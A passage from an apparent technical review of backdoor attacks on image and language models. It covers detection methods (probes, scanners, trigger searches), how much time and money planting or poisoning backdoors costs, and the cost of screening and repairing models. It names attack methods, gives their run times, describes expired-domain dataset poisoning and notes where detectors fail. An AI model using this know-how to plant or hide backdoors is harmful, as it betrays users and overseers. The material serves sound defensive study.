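TNC_t(c) = mean squared difference between ε̂_t(c) and ε̂_{t−1}(c)

This number changes smoothly with ordinary prompts but jumps at certain steps with triggered ones, presumably because the backdoor pulls the picture towards its target. The auditor calculates the normal range for each step from 500 clean samples and flags prompts whose values fall outside it.

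The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but the company running the model has to supply its noise estimates, which an ordinary online interface does not provide. The company can then repair the model without identifying the trigger words, by creating variants of the flagged prompt that still contain the trigger and retraining the model only around the abnormal steps. Across five attacks, Wang, Gu and colleagues report average detection accuracy 11% higher than that of earlier methods. The repair disabled the backdoor in an average of 98.5% of triggered samples, with a mild loss of image quality.

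This repair can start only after the detector has flagged a triggered prompt, so a backdoor that nobody has used yet would stay in the model. The method also requires the company to give the auditor honest records, which makes it better suited to a company that unknowingly adopted a backdoored model than to one that planted the backdoor itself.

*TokenScanner* (2026) checks LoRA add-ons before anyone uses them. It scores every token in the text encoder's vocabulary to find those that behave like triggers. Across seven attack settings, it detected 96.55% of backdoored add-ons and falsely flagged 10.95% of clean ones. The real trigger ranked first in 89.4% of cases and among the top five in 99.4%.

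A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a problem for a large website. If 100 of 10,000 add-ons had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 97 of them and about 1,084 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve would be correct. The list of suspected triggers makes the alarms more useful, because a reviewer can enter the top five tokens for each flagged add-on and look at the pictures it generates.

### Detectors for language models

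Prompts for language models are too varied for anyone to test them all, so many detectors examine the model's internal activity. A linear probe is one of the simplest. The defender collects activity vectors h from two contrasting groups of texts, takes the difference between the group averages, μ₁ and μ₂, and scores new inputs with

s = (μ₁ − μ₂) · h

A high score means the activity resembles the first group. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of hidden threats to AI agents, cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Some of these probes used generic contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

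A probe's false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the defender picks, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine it. If a probe caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and one prompt in 10,000 had a trigger, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the signal may be absent in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade a known probe. The sleeper agents' developers deliberately trained them to behave badly, and a model that learned such behaviour through poisoning might represent it differently.

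*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* chooses the threshold for its detector, UNMASK, from 50 clean prompts to target a 5% false-alarm rate, then checks the threshold on 50 others. The paper also reports low false-alarm rates on unpoisoned models, but with 50 prompts, each false alarm changes the measured rate by two percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders provide a more detailed view of internal activity. They approximate each activity vector as

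h ≈ Σ f_i · d_i

where the d_i are thousands of learned directions, called features, and nearly all the strengths f_i are zero for any given input. A defender could look for a feature that becomes active only in the presence of a trigger. *LLM Forensics* found features that reliably detected the triggers in Gaperon, but its authors could study known backdoors. Without a known trigger, someone has to decide which of the thousands of features is suspicious. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary text may also have no feature for a trigger that it never encountered.

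### Recovering a language model's trigger

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, tries to recover the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, so a poisoned model may reproduce parts of its poisoned examples when it generates text without a prompt. The scanner collects this text, extracts possible triggers and tests them. It needs access to the model, but it doesn't need retraining or any knowledge of the trigger or target.

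According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Other backdoors made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. For these, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The trigger is a tone rather than a fixed phrase, so there is no single string for the model to memorise and repeat. The experiment did not run the full scanner, but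 it suggests that memorisation is much less helpful for finding triggers of this kind.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It compares these changes with those in clean fine-tuned models, so the defender needs suitable clean models. The defender can use one statistic from this comparison either to name a likely trigger or simply to flag the model. With a threshold set at the highest score among clean models, the method flagged every backdoored model in the paper.

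The false-alarm rate depended on how similar the clean models' training was. When the researchers tested six clean models trained under more varied conditions, the method falsely flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. This is encouraging, but six clean models is a very small sample. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, so its true rate could be as high as 21%.

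## What attack and defence cost

Papers on backdoors often describe attacks as cheap. Rawat and colleagues altered StyleGAN in under a day on one V100 processor, while training it took more than 41 days. Zhai and colleagues say their BadT2I attack costs a negligible amount compared with training a text-to-image model from scratch. Both compare attacking a model with training one, but someone who downloads a model does not pay to train it. Whether defence costs more than attack depends on what attackers spend outside the training run, what it costs to check and repair a model, and how many models a defender has to check.

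### Planting a backdoor

Lin and colleagues timed attacks on diffusion models using a server with RTX A6000 graphics cards. The table also gives the amount of poisoned data each attack used.

| Attack | Hidden behaviour | Run time | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes cat | 16.59 seconds | None |
| RickRolling | Dog becomes cat | 4.8 minutes | 25,600 texts |
| PaaS (textual inversion) | Dog becomes cat | 39 minutes | 6 pictures |
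| PaaS (DreamBooth) | Dog becomes cat | 44 minutes | 6 pictures |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 67 minutes | 10% of the training set |
| BadDiffusion | Fixed image | 67 minutes | 10% of the training set |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 3.8 hours | 500 captioned pictures |
| BadT2I | Added patch | 7.0 hours | 500 captioned pictures |
| BiBadDiff | Added patch | 17.3 hours | 850 captioned pictures |
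| TrojDiff | Fixed image | 23.1 hours | 10% of the training set |
| VillanDiffusion, caption version | Fixed image | 29.4 hours (105,772.90 seconds) | 100% of the training set |

The slowest attack took about 6,400 times as long as the fastest. More computing did not reliably produce a better attack. For example, TrojDiff ran about 20 times as long as BadDiffusion and reproduced its target less accurately.

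The data requirements are hard to compare. RickRolling uses 25,600 items, but these are lines of text, which take almost no effort to collect. An attacker who controls the training can also produce poisoned examples automatically, so even poisoning 100% of the training set may take little extra work.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper on poisoning language models, puts the cost of 76 hours on an H200 data-centre processor at roughly $75–150, or $1–2 an hour. At that rate, the slowest attack in the table would cost less than $60 and EvilEdit less than a cent. The StyleGAN attack would cost at most about $50, compared with $1,000–2,000 for the original training. At current prices, the 41-to-1 ratio amounts to a saving of only one or two thousand dollars.

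Zhai and colleagues' own figures for BadT2I are similar to Lin and colleagues'. The patch version needed at least 2,000 training steps. Four A100 processors completed these within two hours, which is at most 8 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Replacing an object or adding a style took 8,000 steps, which would be up to 32 GPU-hours at the same speed.

Larger models take more compute to attack. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model with about 7 billion weights that generates both text and images. One version took about 8 GPU-hours on an A100 and another about 3.5. The highest figure comes from zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, which says the organisers of a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street "apparently" used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion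 weights. That would cost about $7,000–13,000 per model. The figure is second-hand, and the organisers may have used more compute than an attacker would need. If it is roughly right, tampering with a very large model is too expensive for most hobbyists, but a company or a government could easily afford it.

### Placing poisoned data on the web

An attacker without access to the training run has to get poisoned data into someone else's dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what this would have cost at the time. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images themselves. Some addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys one of those domains controls what developers later download from it.

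Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 40,000 of the about 400 million pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01%, for $60. For $1,000, they could have controlled part of any of the ten datasets they studied, ranging from at least 0.02% to at least 0.79% depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally cheaper to poison because more of the domains hosting their pictures had expired.

This price covers the pictures but not a working backdoor, because the published list fixes the captions. The buyer can swap in a picture that does not match its caption, but cannot add a trigger to the caption. The figures are also historical, since six of the ten datasets adopted checks that detect changed pictures once Carlini and colleagues had warned the maintainers. In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

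### Costs that run times leave out

A published run time usually covers only the final, successful run. *Token by Token, Compromised* reports an 8-hour attack but estimates that the project used about 1,000 hours of GPU and CPU time in total, including failed experiments. *Pick Your Poison* reports 5,000–8,000 GPU-hours for its published experiments, and unpublished preliminary work roughly doubled that. Later attackers may avoid much of this computation because researchers often publish their code.

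Attackers would still need some skill. Rawat and colleagues note that BAAAN and TrAIL require significant information or expertise, and applying ReX to StyleGAN required a close study of that model's design. None of these papers puts a price on the researchers' time, which probably cost far more than a day on a V100.

The attacker then has to get people to use the altered model. Most models uploaded to Hugging Face reach very few people. Building a reputation or taking over a trusted account could cost much more than the tampering, and none of the attack papers discussed here estimates that cost.

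Finally, someone has to deliver the trigger. For GANs, Rawat and colleagues recommend that companies secure their random number generation, an ordinary precaution that could prevent an attacker from using a working backdoor. Text triggers are easier to deliver, but an attacker who types one into a public image generator mainly affects their own output. To harm another user, the attacker usually has to get the trigger into that user's prompt.

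Attack is therefore cheap in computing time, at least for small and medium-sized models. The full cost of a successful attack is unknown.

### Checking a model

The simplest check is to generate many samples and look at them. Rawat and colleagues drew a million from each of their small generators, but this did not reveal the target. They do not say how long it took, though it was probably fast because a GAN needs only one pass per picture. Diffusion models are much slower. *T2IShield* (2024) reports 14 seconds per picture on an RTX 3080, a gaming card. At that rate, a million pictures would take 162 days.

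Reconstructing the trigger can be much faster. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that searching for a trigger in the starting noise takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 gaming card. The recovered trigger produced the target more than 80% of the time. In Lin and colleagues' tests, BadDiffusion took 67 minutes to plant, about 100 times as long as this search. The hardware differs, but not by enough to explain the gap, so checking one model for this kind of backdoor takes less computing than planting it.

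Language models are harder to search because triggers can be several tokens long. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token sequences. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) avoids trying them all. Its search scores every single token, keeps the ten best, tries adding another token to each, and repeats. If T is the time for the first scan, the published totals of 21T for two tokens and 51T for three fit the formula

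cost = T · (1 + N · (2 + 3 + … + J))

where N is the number of candidates kept and J is the length of the trigger. The cost grows roughly with the square of the length instead of exponentially. If the first scan took ten minutes, a three-token trigger would take eight and a half hours on an A100. The search saves time by discarding nearly all the candidates, so finding nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

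Finding part of a trigger can be enough to expose a backdoor. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the method ranked one piece of a four-piece trigger first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying likely completions. The method requires clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe their scanner for language models, which needs no retraining, as practical and scalable. However, generating text from the suspect model takes much more computation than scoring existing text, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The scanner was also tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that it cannot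 certify a large frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 is 48 times the size of the largest model tested. The puzzle contestants had DeepSeek-V3's full weights and could query its internal activity, but their first approach, sending the models a wide variety of prompts, did not work well.

### Checking every prompt

Some defences check inputs, so they require computation for as long as the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026), a detector for language-model add-ons, separates the work of setting up for each add-on from the time spent screening each prompt, which delays every answer.

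*Probe before You Talk* (2025) gives timings for a filter that samples several short replies to each prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ten replies took 2.78 seconds one after another and 0.67 seconds as a batch. If each check occupied a GPU for the full 0.67 seconds, a service with a million prompts a day would need 186 extra GPU-hours daily, or about $190–370. A large service could probably reduce this by batching different users' prompts. Even so, a year of screening would cost more than any of the attacks priced above.

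Filters for image generators add proportionally less time, because generating an image is already slow. *T2IShield*'s two detectors take 0.009 and 0.036 seconds per image, which adds 0.06% and 0.25% to the generation time. Only for flagged prompts, finding the trigger word takes another 39 seconds and editing the model takes 5 to 63 seconds.

False alarms can greatly increase the delay. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of prompts, and each alarm led to the search and the faster edit, the average delay would be about 2.2 seconds per picture, or 16% of the generation time. In tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues on five attacks, the two detectors had average accuracies of 54% and 57%, only slightly better than guessing if half the prompts had triggers. UFID reached 65% but generated four pictures for each prompt.

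### Repairing a model

The effort needed to repair a backdoored model depends mainly on what the defender already knows. Wang, Gu and colleagues' method starts from one triggered prompt that a detector has caught. It takes about three minutes on an A100, or at most ten cents of computing, while planting the backdoor could take hours. The method also needs only 500 clean samples for the detector, 100 variants of the caught prompt, and a second image generator to show what the pictures should look like. Someone has to check by eye that the second generator handles the prompt normally.

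A defender who knows nothing about the trigger can use much more compute and still achieve less. Zhai and colleagues' patch backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report how long this took, but at the speed of their attack it would have taken up to 40 GPU-hours, about five times as many as the shortest version of the attack.

Rawat and colleagues say that distillation takes a lot of computation because it has to adjust every weight in the new model, and they doubt that it is practical for StyleGAN. They publish no timings for distillation or pruning. StyleGAN's 26 million weights are few by current standards, so distilling it may now be practical, but the computation required is a serious obstacle for models a thousand times larger. Retraining from scratch removes the dependence on the supplier's weights, but it requires the full training run that the user wanted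 to avoid, as well as training data that the user can trust.

For some repairs, the loss of image quality is a bigger drawback than the computing required. The table shows Wang, Gu and colleagues' averages over four attacks on Stable Diffusion. UCE and ReFACT are existing methods for editing what a model associates with a word.

| Repair | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
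| None | 84.9% | 42.89 |
| ReFACT | 48.5% | 43.02 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.21 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues' method | 1.5% | 42.40 |

UCE takes about five seconds in *T2IShield*'s timings, but in these tests it doubled the FID. A company that sells pictures might prefer to discard the model rather than accept worse images. The new method avoids this trade-off in its developers' own tests, but an independent comparison would be useful.

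Lin and colleagues' benchmark reports run times for attacks but not for the four defences, which it assesses by their effects on the backdoor and on image quality. Published evidence on the resources required is therefore better for attacks than for defences, and this alone makes the two hard to compare.

### One attack against a thousand downloads

Suppose a company downloads 1,000 diffusion models of the kind BadDiffusion attacks, and one of them has a backdoor. The attacker used 67 minutes of processor time, worth about $1–2. The company runs the 40-second trigger search on every model, which takes 11 hours and costs $11–22. That is about ten times the attacker's computing bill, although each check costs about a hundredth as much as the attack. With fewer than about 100 downloads, the company would spend less on computing than the attacker.

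Staff time changes the picture. If n is the number of models, s the computing cost of one scan, f the share of clean models wrongly flagged and r the cost of reviewing an alarm, the total is approximately

n · (s + f · r)

An and colleagues set one version of their detector, Elijah, to flag 5% of clean models. At that rate, the company would get about 50 false alarms. If an analyst paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each, the reviews would cost $2,500, more than 100 times the cost of the computing. The analyst's time and pay are assumptions, and the scan time and false-alarm rate come from different detectors. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the combined cost of scanning and review almost in half, while a faster scanner would hardly reduce it.

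On these numbers, defence costs over a thousand times as much as attack. But the comparison includes the company's staff and leaves out the attacker's, along with whatever the attacker spent on getting the model onto the company's list. The ratio also does not determine whether screening is worthwhile. That depends on the harm it prevents. If p is the chance that the downloads include a backdoor that would cause harm, d the chance that the scan detects it, and L the loss it would cause, screening pays for itself when

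p · d · L > cost of screening

If p is 1% and d is 92%, the lower end of Elijah's detection rates in its developers' tests, spending $2,500 is justified if the loss would exceed about $270,000. A loss that large is plausible for a company that builds products on generated images, but not for a hobbyist.

The example also uses a kind of backdoor that favours the defender. The 40-second search looks for triggers in the starting noise, so it would miss one in a prompt, such as EvilEdit's, which takes less than 17 seconds to plant. Companies download language models more often, and each scan of one could take hours instead of seconds.

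### Sharing the cost

The example assumes that every company does its own screening. If 500 companies download the same 1,000 models, together they screen each model 500 times. A repository could scan each model once and publish the result.

Hugging Face lists about 3.2 million models. At 40 seconds each, scanning them all would take about 35,000 GPU-hours and cost $35,000–71,000. Scanning just the 1.5% of repositories that account for nearly all downloads would take 22 days on one GPU. With a 5% false-alarm rate and half an hour per review, checking the false alarms from those repositories would take about 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The scanning estimates are too low, because most popular models are much larger than the ones behind the 40-second figure. But even if each scan took 100 times as long, scanning the most downloaded models would take about 53,000 GPU-hours,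 which a large repository could afford.

Attackers can reach many users with one backdoor, but shared screening considerably weakens this advantage because one scan can cover the same users. The main risk is that all of them rely on the same scanner, so if it misses a backdoor, they all receive a compromised model that appears to be verified as safe. Developers also keep modifying models, and each modified version needs a new scan.

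Wang, Gu and colleagues think hosting platforms should have a duty to audit the models they offer. Their method needs records of a model's noise estimates, which a company might not want to share in case a competitor uses them to copy the model. The researchers suggest analysing the records inside isolated hardware that releases only the result, but they have not built or priced this.

Provenance checks can make some scans unnecessary. A company that gets StyleGAN from a third party can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of Nvidia's original. A match rules out later tampering of the kind Rawat and colleagues carried out. The check is quick and doesn't require knowing the trigger. However, it can't show whether the original was clean, and a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack because people often convert or fine-tune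 models for legitimate reasons.

Hashes have similar limits for training data. The hash checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended confirm that a developer receives the same picture that the dataset's maintainers indexed. They would reject a picture that a new domain owner had substituted, but accept one that was already poisoned when the maintainers found it. They also reject pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed, so the developer loses some data.
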